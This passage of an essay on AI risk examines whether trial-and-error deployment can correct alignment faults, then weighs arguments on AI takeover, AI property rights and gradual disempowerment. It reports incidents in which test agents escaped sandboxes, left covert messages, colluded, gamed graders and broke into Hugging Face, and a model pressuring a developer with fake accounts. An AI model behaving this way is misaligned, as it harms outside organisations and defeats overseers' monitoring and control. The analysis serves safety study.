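Yudkowsky accepts part of this. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he says that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems. He even thinks they would solve alignment within a hundred years if they could go back in time and try again after every disaster. But he worries that what they learn from weak systems will not be enough. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much people can learn about strong systems from weak ones.

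The founders could also reply that no single AI will ever be in a position to win. In their forecast, AIs work throughout the economy, and each has many rivals. Carlsmith also thinks people should aim for a world in which no one AI could take over, but he lists three other ways AIs could end up in control.

| How AIs could disempower humans | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| One AI acts alone | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
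| Several AIs coordinate | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and keep them from coordinating |
| Many AIs seize power separately within a short time | Very little, since cutting off communication would not be enough |
| Many AIs seize power separately over a long time | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

Broad automation makes the first of these less likely but may make the others more likely. A company may need one AI to defend it against hacking by another, and an army may need AI weapons to fight an enemy that has them. As AIs take over such jobs, they could collectively become stronger than everyone else, even if none could win alone. Carlsmith thinks that if development continues unabated, some group of AIs will probably reach that position. They might not need a plan, because a war or natural disaster could give many of them the same opportunity at once, or one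 AI's rebellion could prompt others to join.

### Four conditions for correction

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agrees with the founders about the value of trial and error. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he writes that people will probably survive if they can handle alignment by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He concludes that safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where this approach fails. This advice does not show that such cases are likely.

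Repeated deployment can correct a fault only if people can see the fault, survive it, trace it to its cause, and fix it in a way that still works in stronger models. Developers who miss a fault or fail to fix it can usually try again with the next version, but they can't if the fault does harm from which nobody recovers.

A simple model shows how these conditions interact. Suppose that in each release, a fault has a chance *d* of causing a disaster from which nobody recovers. If it does not, developers have a chance *q* of noticing the fault, finding its cause and fixing it permanently. Otherwise it returns in the next release. The chance that disaster comes before the fix is

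*d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *q*)

If *d* is 1 per cent and *q* is 50 per cent, the risk is about 2 per cent. If the fault is harder to find and *q* is only 5 per cent, the risk rises to 17 per cent. If *q* stays at 50 per cent but *d* rises to 10 per cent, the risk is 18 per cent. Repeated deployment therefore works well for faults that are mild and easy to find. Stronger AI could make faults both more dangerous and harder to find.

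### Seeing the fault

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is a good test of the founders' argument. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. It did well on standard tests, and the few users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release checks measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update.

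OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and other signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Much as the founders would expect, widespread use exposed within days a fault that the company's tests had missed.

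Some faults are harder to notice than blatant flattery, however. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors, but they also stop their software from reporting others. He fears that training models on human ratings does something similar, by removing the faults that raters notice and leaving the rest harder to see. GPT-4o only partly fits this account, because the update made its flattery more conspicuous. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check.

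Other faults take too long to appear. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but also made people less intelligent and more aggressive. No laboratory test of an engine could have revealed the damage, which became clear only after decades of widespread use. An AI that gave subtly bad advice might do similar harm before anyone connected the advice with its effects.

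The incidents of 2026 went unnoticed for longer than the GPT-4o fault. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes AI agents working on difficult cybersecurity tests. They were supposed to have no internet access, and most were supposed to work separately. But they found ways onto the internet, left messages for one another, and in July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly looking for ways to cheat on their tests.

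An internal team at OpenAI had seen some of the forbidden messages and internet use in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alarm went off on 19 July, about eight weeks after the first observations, and the company connected the two events the next day. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning but had not used them on these tests. When it later ran them on the records, it found they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

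Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, the company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins, each at a different organisation and the earliest in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The review missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic found about seven months later, in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator.

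Evidence of these faults was in the companies' records the whole time, but someone had to look for it and understand what it meant. That may be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute expected. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

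### Surviving the fault

People recovered from all these failures. GPT-4o's flattery may have harmed some users, but OpenAI still had the previous version, and the new one did nothing to prevent its removal. Engineers take this for granted with cars and planes, which can't interfere with a recall.

The break-in at Hugging Face was more serious. Redwood Research, which investigated it with METR, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents obtained limited private data there and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said its products and customer data were unaffected.

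In 2024 a reader of Carlsmith's essay remarked that nobody worries about Siri, Apple's voice assistant, coordinating to give everyone wrong directions. OpenAI's agents did coordinate and divide up the work, although nobody had planned it. But they also interfered with one another's work, and some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. One agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. The founders can reasonably cite the refusals as evidence that AIs will not automatically side with one another, but the agent that changed its mind shows how one AI's misconduct can spread to others.

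People could recover partly because the agents were trying to get test answers, so they had little reason to hide for years or make themselves impossible to remove. Agents with the same access and longer-term goals could have done damage that was harder to undo. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agrees but warns on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". That is her personal judgement, but nobody can know how many warnings remain, so it would be unwise to rely on getting another.

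The first visible sign of a fault could sometimes be the disaster itself. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator works as promised, and the plans spread around the world before somebody discovers that it is easy to turn into a bomb, which the AI would have disclosed if asked.

### Finding the cause

OpenAI gave a plausible explanation for the flattery within a week. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, but together they seem to have made the model more inclined to please people. The company called this an early assessment.

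OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment among the other causes of the Hugging Face incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It had some good evidence of the persistence. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour.

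Even so, the agents acted partly on a mistaken belief about what would be rewarded. Many already had the correct answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days, because they had read that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra effort earned them nothing. A developer who looked only at the grading program would not have discovered this belief.

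In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mostly mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The July explanation did not fully account for the behavior of Mythos 5, which reasoned correctly that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real, then talked itself into believing that it was not, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026.

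Developers can change their minds as they learn more, as the founders expect. But they have to find the right explanation for a problem before they can choose a good remedy. Separating the tests from the internet would solve an operational problem but would not fix the motivated reasoning.

### Fixes that carry over

A fix can work on one version and fail on the next, or treat a symptom without removing the cause. In early July, for example, OpenAI's security team closed a route that the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July agents had built a new message board by a different method.

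Withdrawing the GPT-4o update also only restored an older model and did not fix the fault. The more lasting remedy was to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. Both changes should help with later models if their sycophancy is similar enough to that of the GPT-4o update for the tests to detect it.

OpenAI made broader changes after the break-in. It isolated its test environments more thoroughly, extended its monitoring, and began training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. It also tested models with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. With these safeguards, models attacked infrastructure less often in the same cybersecurity test, in some cases by a factor of a hundred or more. This supports the founders, because OpenAI had developed the safeguards through experience with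 products in use. But the safeguards don't change the model's underlying tendencies, so they might not restrain a stronger model.

Anthropic's history is less encouraging. The company's safety reports on earlier models had already described both of the faults it blamed for its incidents, but those faults still led to break-ins.

Newer versions show some sign of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in Anthropic's July report, continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped when it realised this. Anthropic cautions that three incidents, each in a different situation, are not a controlled comparison. Mythos 5 later did worse in AISI's test, where it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious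 Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised the test. Until this is settled, it is hard to know whether the fix carried over.

### What customers and regulators correct

Erdil and Besiroglu predicted in 2023 that firms would slow down out of self-interest if misalignment appeared early and cost them money. Something like this happened in 2026. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models. In late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, at what it called significant cost. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of trouble.

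Commercial pressure works best on faults that annoy customers. A business will not pay for an AI accountant that invents figures or an AI programmer that deletes files, so developers have a strong reason to fix both. But the same pressure helped to produce the GPT-4o fault, because users liked the flattering answers and the release therefore scored well on the company's measures of customer satisfaction.

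Customers also have little influence over faults they never encounter. OpenAI never meant to release the model most responsible for the July break-in, and the victims were other organisations. Lawsuits or a damaged reputation may still hurt a developer, but only if someone discovers what happened and traces it to that developer.

The largest risks are the hardest for a market to correct. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could spend $10 billion on a delay that would remove a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion. On average, the delay would save the world $100 billion. But shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so it would save them only about $1 billion. They therefore have a financial reason to go ahead, although managers might still choose to wait, since they would suffer the disaster too. Competition adds to the pressure to go ahead, because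 a rival may not wait.

Governments can fill some of this gap. Britain's AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident with Mythos 5. AISI said on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its testing after tightening internet access, monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidering how it designs them.

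The European Union has responded more slowly. Its AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI in August 2026. According to Euronews, it has since demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient (relayed by Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Lawyers dispute whether the law covers these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg reported that formal cases could open in December, though the decision might slip into January (relayed by Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Fines could reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 6 December the EU was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently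 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Customers do not give developers a reason to prevent harm to outsiders, but a large fine would. Yet five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the EU had not opened a case, and Anthropic had already replaced Mythos 5 twice. If AI systems took over AI research, new versions could arrive even faster, leaving less time to correct each one.

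## The case that unaligned AIs would trade and not fight

Even if training and later corrections both fail for some AIs, and these end up capable, widely used and with goals that no human intended, the founders of Mechanize think they would probably not seize power. Barnett gave his reasons in the April 2024 thread in which he also called alignment somewhat easy. He is sceptical of the treacherous turn because he thinks no individual AI is likely ever to be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments and institutions by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, then find jobs and exchange their work for property. He thinks these AIs might well leave humans better off, because trade and specialisation can make both sides richer.

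He does not assume that AIs will stay less intelligent than people. He argues that genetically engineered humans might surpass everyone else in intelligence and in the ability to deceive, yet he would expect most of them to work within existing institutions. But engineered humans would presumably keep ordinary human motives, which unaligned AIs might lack. His claim is also only about a single AI acting by surprise, so it does not rule out a group of AIs acting together, or one that gains influence openly over many years.

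That December, Barnett (2024) turned this forecast into a proposal to give AIs some rights, in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expected that within about a decade AI agents would be able to plan far ahead and act on their own, and he thought some would have goals humans did not share. At first these AIs would be too weak to take over, and their owners could modify them or shut them down at any time. They might try to escape by copying themselves to outside computers, or ask for freedom. Barnett argued that an AI without rights has good reason to hide its goals, while one that can own property and sign contracts can pursue them openly. He would still keep some controls on AIs and refuse them some rights. If alignment turned out to be easy, he thought the rights would cost little, since aligned AIs could give their income to the humans they served.

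In Barnett's later argument, peace depends partly on a legal reform that he expected to be very unpopular with the public, at least at first.

### Power and conquest

In April 2025 Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu a question from Kokotajlo about when AIs would have more physical power than humans. Erdil objected that this meant imagining a separate AI economy. Besiroglu said that AIs would do better to use existing markets and supply chains than to "set up shop on some island". Erdil agreed that AIs would eventually drive most of the economy and could probably take over if they somehow all decided to. But he did not think an imbalance of power was enough to predict a conquest, and gave the example that the United States could easily invade Guatemala but doesn't.

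Erdil thinks AIs would have little to gain from fighting. They would start as a small part of an economy that already has rules for working together, and they would lose something by breaking those rules. Suppose AIs come to receive 99 per cent of all income. Seizing the last 1 per cent would raise their income by about 1 per cent, so they would end up worse off if the upheaval reduced output by more than that.

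Guatemala is an awkward example because in 1954 the CIA organised a coup that removed its elected government without the American army invading. A weak country may lose control of its affairs even if it is not worth conquering. Erdil's calculation also assumes that robbing humans would disrupt business among the AIs. If the AIs could take human property while still respecting each other's, output might hardly fall.

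Patel replied that conquerors have often been part of the local economy. The Spanish relied on local workers to mine silver in the Americas. The East India Company had few British staff for a country the size of India, so it depended on Indian workers. It could have gone on trading with India's rulers, but it took over instead. Erdil accepted that these cases were relevant but did not want to go into the history.

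Erdil also doubted that "all AI" was a natural group, and compared the idea to young people uniting against everyone else. Patel pointed out that conquerors do not need to be united. Hernán Cortés had to interrupt his campaign in Mexico to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and the indigenous peoples still lost. Patel added that many AIs would be copies of one another and might find it easier to deal with each other than with humans.

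The break-in at Hugging Face offers some evidence for both, since many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack and others refused on ethical grounds. AIs evidently do not all take the same side, but an attack may not need all of them to join.

The colonial comparison is far from exact. Humans build AIs, own them and can inspect them, and nobody in Mexico had such control over Cortés. But the Spanish needed local people to work the mines, and AIs that could do every job would not need human workers. Patel's cases show that trading with people and depending on their labour is not enough to prevent conquest, although they do not show that AIs would behave like the East India Company.

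### What a settlement would leave to humans

Besiroglu told Patel that people have a naive idea of what causes wars. He said opponents with different values can usually find a compromise unless something else goes wrong, such as misjudging each other's strength or regarding a piece of land as too sacred to trade. If AIs had a lot to gain by dominating humans, he would expect them to negotiate, because a war would waste resources.

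This argument comes from research on international relations. Barnett cites its best-known source, *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders would ever choose something as destructive and risky as war. He showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to war.

Imagine that AIs and humans are dividing a prize worth 1, such as all the world's resources. If they fight, the AIs win with probability *p* and the winner takes everything. War costs the AIs *a* and humans *h*, so by fighting the AIs can expect *p* − *a* and humans can expect 1 − *p* − *h*. Let *x* be the share that a settlement leaves to humans. Both sides prefer it to war if

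1 − *p* − *h* < *x* < 1 − *p* + *a*

The shares between these two limits make up the *bargaining range*. Its width is *a* + *h*, the two sides' combined losses from war, so there is room for agreement if war causes any losses. This holds however much the two sides' values differ, as long as each wants more of the prize.

The table shows the range in three cases. The evenly matched case is adapted from *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), a *Virginia Law Review* article by a law professor and a philosopher.

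| AIs' chance of winning | Cost of war to AIs | Cost of war to humans | Human share that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 5% to 15% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 0% to 1.1% |

Rational opponents would make peace in all three cases, but the terms for humans get much worse as AIs become stronger. In the last case humans keep at most 1.1 per cent, and they might have to accept almost nothing because they would expect nothing from a war.

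Even a small share of a much larger economy could be worth a great deal. At 30 per cent growth a year, output would rise a hundredfold in under 18 years, and 1 per cent of it would then equal the world's entire output today. Barnett has this sort of growth in mind when he says that humans could retire comfortably even after a rather bad bargain. But the model gives no reason to expect 1 per cent rather than 0.01 per cent, and AIs could demand new terms whenever their position improved.

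Patel raised the same problem with a historical example. China's Qing dynasty may have done better by making concessions to Britain during the Opium Wars than by fighting to the end, but it would have been better off if the British had never come. He thought humans might likewise give up control peacefully because they knew they would lose a war. Besiroglu replied that he would worry much less about a peaceful process, and that people might benefit from it.

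### When bargaining fails

Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational opponents might fight anyway. They may have private information about their strength and determination and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to make promises the other side can trust.

Suppose the AIs believe they have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, but humans put the AIs' chance at 60 per cent. If each side would lose 5 per cent of the prize by fighting, the AIs will insist on at least 85 per cent and humans on at least 35 per cent. Those demands add up to 120 per cent, so no division can satisfy both. An AI that hid its abilities during testing could cause a misunderstanding like this, and so could humans who exaggerated their ability to shut it down.

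Promises are hard to trust when one side is gaining strength. Suppose AIs have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 99 per cent chance in ten years. With war costs of 5 per cent, humans could expect 65 per cent of the prize from fighting today. If they waited, they could get at most the 1.1 per cent in the table. The AIs might sincerely promise them half, but nothing would force the AIs to keep that promise ten years later. Humans would therefore have a reason to act first, and AIs that understood this would have a reason to act before humans did. The founders forecast a change in power of about this size, although they expect it to take decades.

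Some prizes cannot be divided, which is a further obstacle to a deal. Land and computing power are easy to split, but two sides cannot each have the final say over whether an AI gets shut down. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems too. In principle the two sides could draw lots, with the same odds of winning as in a war and none of the destruction, but the loser would have to honour the result.

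### Contracts and property for AIs

Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. They consider AIs that have their own goals, can think strategically, and might win a fight against humans but can't be sure of it. The law treats such an AI as its developer's property. If a replacement would serve the developer better, the developer has every reason to delete or retrain the AI, and the courts and police will support that decision. The AI therefore has every reason to resist, and threatening to punish it won't deter it because it already expects to be shut down.

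They represent this with the following illustrative payoffs. "Attack" means trying to permanently disempower the other side, which for humans includes shutting an AI down.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by keeping the peace. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each, a situation game theorists call a *prisoner's dilemma*.

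Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted. They doubt it would work, because it benefits AIs only at the expense of humans, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it eventually. It is also fragile, because it depends on the payoffs. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 of that to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs. Humans would then keep at most 2,999, which is less than they would get by leaving the AIs alone.

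Courts could not enforce a mutual promise not to attack, since a successful attacker would leave no court standing, but they can enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own projects. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own what they earn and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by a surprise attack, so an AI that expects trade to continue should prefer trading to attacking.

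This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Allowing for impatience could defeat the argument, though Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that it would generally just require more exchanges. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, trading forever is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06 per cent. With one exchange a day, that is a discount of about 20 per cent a year. A risk of deletion has the same effect as impatience, and developers currently replace their models within months. An AI that expected to be replaced that quickly would have little reason to wait for the rewards of trade. Legal protection might give it a reason, but only if it trusted that protection.

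Trust matters even if the rewards are large enough. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still the best response, so war remains a possible outcome alongside peace. This makes the new game what game theorists call a *stag hunt*. Let *V* be the value of lasting trade to an AI, and *q* the probability it gives to humans keeping the peace. With the payoffs above, the AI does better by trading if

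*q* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000)

The AI needs to be only 17 per cent confident in humans when *V* is 10,000, but 91 per cent confident when *V* is 5,100. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans could exploit weak AIs for free, so paying them would be a costly and therefore believable sign of good intentions.

They cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but none of the people involved could have eliminated the other side with little loss to themselves, and they all had human feelings about violence.

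Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities, and they would make AIs disclose information to regulators. They admit that rights could make matters worse if an AI used its earnings to become unstoppable. The scheme also fails if humans have nothing left that AIs want to buy. If an AI could already defeat humans with almost no loss to itself, they think humans would die whether or not it had rights.

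Salib and Goldstein expect both humans and AIs to attempt conquest under current law, so their article only weakly supports the view that unaligned AIs would trade *by default*.

Guive Assadi, who now runs Mechanize, also argued for AI property rights on the podcast AXRP in February 2026. He thinks AIs that came to rely on the same property system as humans would not rob or kill people, because that would undermine a system they valued. This is close to Erdil's point about norms, in that anyone who sees others lose everything has reason to worry about being next.

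A case that Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote tests this idea. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Lenders could not recover money they had lent to imprisoned merchants, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese in general. Robbing one group did damage the whole system, as Assadi's argument implies. But the Inquisition kept confiscating assets because it got the money and other people bore most of the cost. AIs might also worry less than those foreign traders did, because an AI would have little reason to fear for its own property if only humans ever lost theirs.

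### Would AIs obey the law?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes challenged Barnett in a long exchange below the December 2024 post. Barnett had argued that AIs would deceive people because they lacked rights. Byrnes compared giving them rights to giving burglars money so they no longer have to sneak in at night. Wherever the law sets its limits, he argued, an AI that wants something illegal will look for a way to get it. He also argued that if developers could make AIs sincerely unwilling to start pandemics, they could also make them unwilling to own property.

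Barnett replied with the standard example of an unaligned AI, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were about as capable as a human, stealing would be a poor strategy, because its owners or the police might switch it off and it would then make no paperclips. With legal rights, it could earn money and buy paperclips. Barnett conceded that this would not restrain an AI that valued theft for its own sake, but he thought very few possible goals were like that.

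Byrnes answered that the AI could make some paperclips without property, more with property, and more still if it could also start pandemics. AIs do not get sick, so many of them might profit from the upheaval a pandemic caused. He imagined an AI whose human partners in a contract were managing their side badly. It could expect to double its wealth if they died, and it would have a 40 per cent chance of being caught if it killed them. If being caught cost it everything, it would still end up with an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth. Punishment could deter it only if the chance of detection were above 50 per cent.

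Byrnes did not think Fearon's argument helped here. The peaceful alternative would be for humans to pay the AI not to release the disease, which is extortion. An AI that could start a pandemic secretly might not be able to threaten one openly. And if humans paid, the same AI or another one could soon demand far more.

Barnett thought that starting a pandemic would be a bad plan for AIs as long as humans controlled most of the physical world, because the survivors would retaliate. Later, AIs could harm humans more easily but would have less reason to, just as few people today have a reason to attack hunter-gatherers, who hardly ever stand in the way of anyone's goals. To the objection that AIs might harm humans incidentally, as people harm wild animals by destroying their habitats, he replied that humans, unlike wild animals, can negotiate and might be able to enhance their own abilities.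 He also thought AIs might develop norms that protect weaker agents, because each AI could expect stronger ones to overtake it one day.

His answer about the near future is convincing for AIs that humans could defeat and would probably catch. The hunter-gatherer comparison is much less reassuring. Farming societies took most of hunter-gatherers' land even though hunter-gatherers could negotiate, and they took it because they wanted it, not because its inhabitants were a threat.

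The deepest disagreement was about why humans obey the law. Barnett thinks people rarely plan crimes because crime rarely benefits them. In his view, when cheating does benefit people, it spreads until institutions find a way to stop it, as it did among students after ChatGPT appeared. He thinks cultures developed respect for contracts and property because it worked, so he expects rational AIs in similar situations to develop it too.

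Byrnes agreed that norms come from culture but argued that the desire to follow them is innate. Most people never consider whether they could get away with murder, because they want to do what the people they respect would approve of. He guessed that about 1 per cent of people lack this motive, and that the other 99 per cent keep them in check, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. If nearly everyone lacked it, the police, judges, soldiers and tax inspectors would also be looking for chances to cheat, and a society would need far stricter safeguards than any existing society has.

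Another reader suggested corporations and states as a better comparison, since they pursue their own interests quite ruthlessly but institutions still restrain them to some extent. Byrnes replied that both are run by people, who need a planet with breathable air. AIs with identical goals could also work together far more closely than the staff of any company.

Barnett could answer that AIs learn from human writing and may pick up the human respect for norms from it. The agents that refused to attack Hugging Face are some evidence for this. But the argument from trade was meant to show that humans would be safe even if alignment failed. If peace requires AIs to sincerely respect the law, then it requires alignment to have at least partly succeeded.

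Byrnes's remaining objection is that AIs which do not care about humans could all gain by forming a coalition to take what humans own and share it among themselves. Barnett replied briefly that even AIs which extorted wealth from humans would probably leave them better off than if AI had never existed, because the economy would be so much larger. He acknowledged that he had not fully defended this claim, and it leaves open whether such a coalition would form.

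Buck Shlegeris, who studies how to safely use AIs that can't be trusted, joined the discussion in June 2025. He thought collusion among AIs was much more likely than Barnett did, mainly because Barnett expected their abilities to develop more gradually and to be spread more widely. Even so, he leaned towards making it easier for AIs to own property. He would pay AIs and also guard against them, as a bank pays its tellers and makes it hard for them to steal. Barnett objected that a salary means nothing to an AI that can't count on being allowed to spend it. Shlegeris agreed that legal protection would help, but noted that governments sometimes confiscate property, so an AI would still be taking a risk.

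Many AIs will probably be useful for some time before they are strong enough to win a war, and in that period property rights could give them something to lose. Byrnes's pandemic example still applies to any AI that could do great harm in secret and expect to get away with it. His point about coalitions grows stronger as automation spreads, because once AIs do almost all work, a coalition against humans might already include the police.

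## Gradual disempowerment: how humans could lose influence without a revolt

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), first released in January 2025, describes how people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever broke the law or wanted power. The paper calls this *gradual disempowerment*. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well largely because they could not run without people, and that this reason will disappear once AI can do what people do, and do it better. It concludes that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

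### What institutions need from people

People supply the economy with work, decisions and demand. A firm has to pay its staff enough to come to work, and they can quit, strike or tell a journalist what the firm is doing. Customers influence what firms produce by what they buy. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace workers and then take over economic decisions too. The work would still get done, but employees could no longer slow a harmful project by refusing to take part. If wages disappeared, ordinary people's spending would also have less effect on what firms produced. Kulveit adds that people in Britain and the United States often think of property rights as very stable, although owners depend on a state to enforce them.

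Culture includes news, jokes, religion and political ideas. Until now, only humans have invented ideas, passed them on and lived by them. This has limited how harmful culture can become, because a doctrine that persuaded all its followers to stop eating would die out with them. AIs can write stories, choose which ones people see, and keep people company in place of friends. They could also pass ideas to one another. An ideology hostile to human life could then keep spreading even if it ruined every human group that adopted it.

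States need people as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and voters. A government that wants to fire on a crowd has to find soldiers willing to do it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a bureaucracy can do only what the officials who deal with the public every day can think of and are prepared to carry out. AI police and administrators would remove this limit. Politicians might also ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means, so they could understand and decide less and less even while elections continued.

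In all three systems, people have influence partly because they can withhold something. They also benefit when an institution looks after them out of self-interest, as an employer does by training its staff. Automation weakens both protections, regardless of the AI's goals.

### Why states have looked after their citizens

A related argument concerns capital, here meaning both productive equipment and the money to buy it. Today, rich investors often struggle to turn money into results. They have to find gifted people, cannot copy them, and the best ones may care more about their work than about pay. An AI system that can do research has none of these drawbacks, because anyone who can afford enough chips can run a thousand copies. Money would then buy results more reliably than ever, while people without money would lose their main way of earning it. Whoever was rich and powerful when AI replaced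 human labour might stay that way indefinitely.

Governments would face different incentives too. Since the Industrial Revolution, a state that wanted to be strong has usually needed skilled workers, a prosperous middle class and enough freedom for science to flourish. Feudal rulers did better by taking what they could from illiterate peasants and spending it on wars with their neighbours. A state with an automated economy and army would have little to gain from either taking from its people or investing in them.

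Suppose, for example, that educating a child costs the government $150,000 and raises that child's lifetime earnings by $1 million. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets back $300,000, twice what it spent. If AI reduces the value of the extra skills by 90 per cent, the government gets back only $30,000 and loses $120,000 on every child. Parents may want schools as much as before, but the government no longer has a financial reason to fund them.

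The right to vote does not depend on a person's economic value, so democracy offers some protection. But only about 13 per cent of the world's people live in liberal democracies, and those countries would also have to compete with rivals that spent less on their citizens and more on AI.

Oil states are the usual historical comparison for gradual disempowerment. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI by the token, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries that live off oil instead of their citizens' labour, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have used oil money to pay for public services and government jobs. But citizens of both monarchies have little say in government, so the two countries may illustrate disempowerment better than the proposal suggests, by showing that people can be comfortable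 and still lack influence.

The comparison doesn't prove that a state with its own source of income must neglect or exclude its people. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil harms democracy, and their results often fail to replicate. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Even so, the danger makes it sensible for governments to pass such taxes, as the proposal recommends, while they still have a reason to care what citizens want.

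European governments depend on taxing work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the public finances of the 27 EU countries, where automation can make public services cheaper but also erodes the tax base. In the model's main scenario, the lost tax outweighs the savings when spending on services rises with income. Automating more of the public sector then increases the pressure on budgets in all but two countries. The model assumes full employment, so it probably understates the problem. Its results suggest that governments will have to find new revenue fairly early, and the more of it they get from AI, the less they will depend on workers.

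### Why it is costly to hold back

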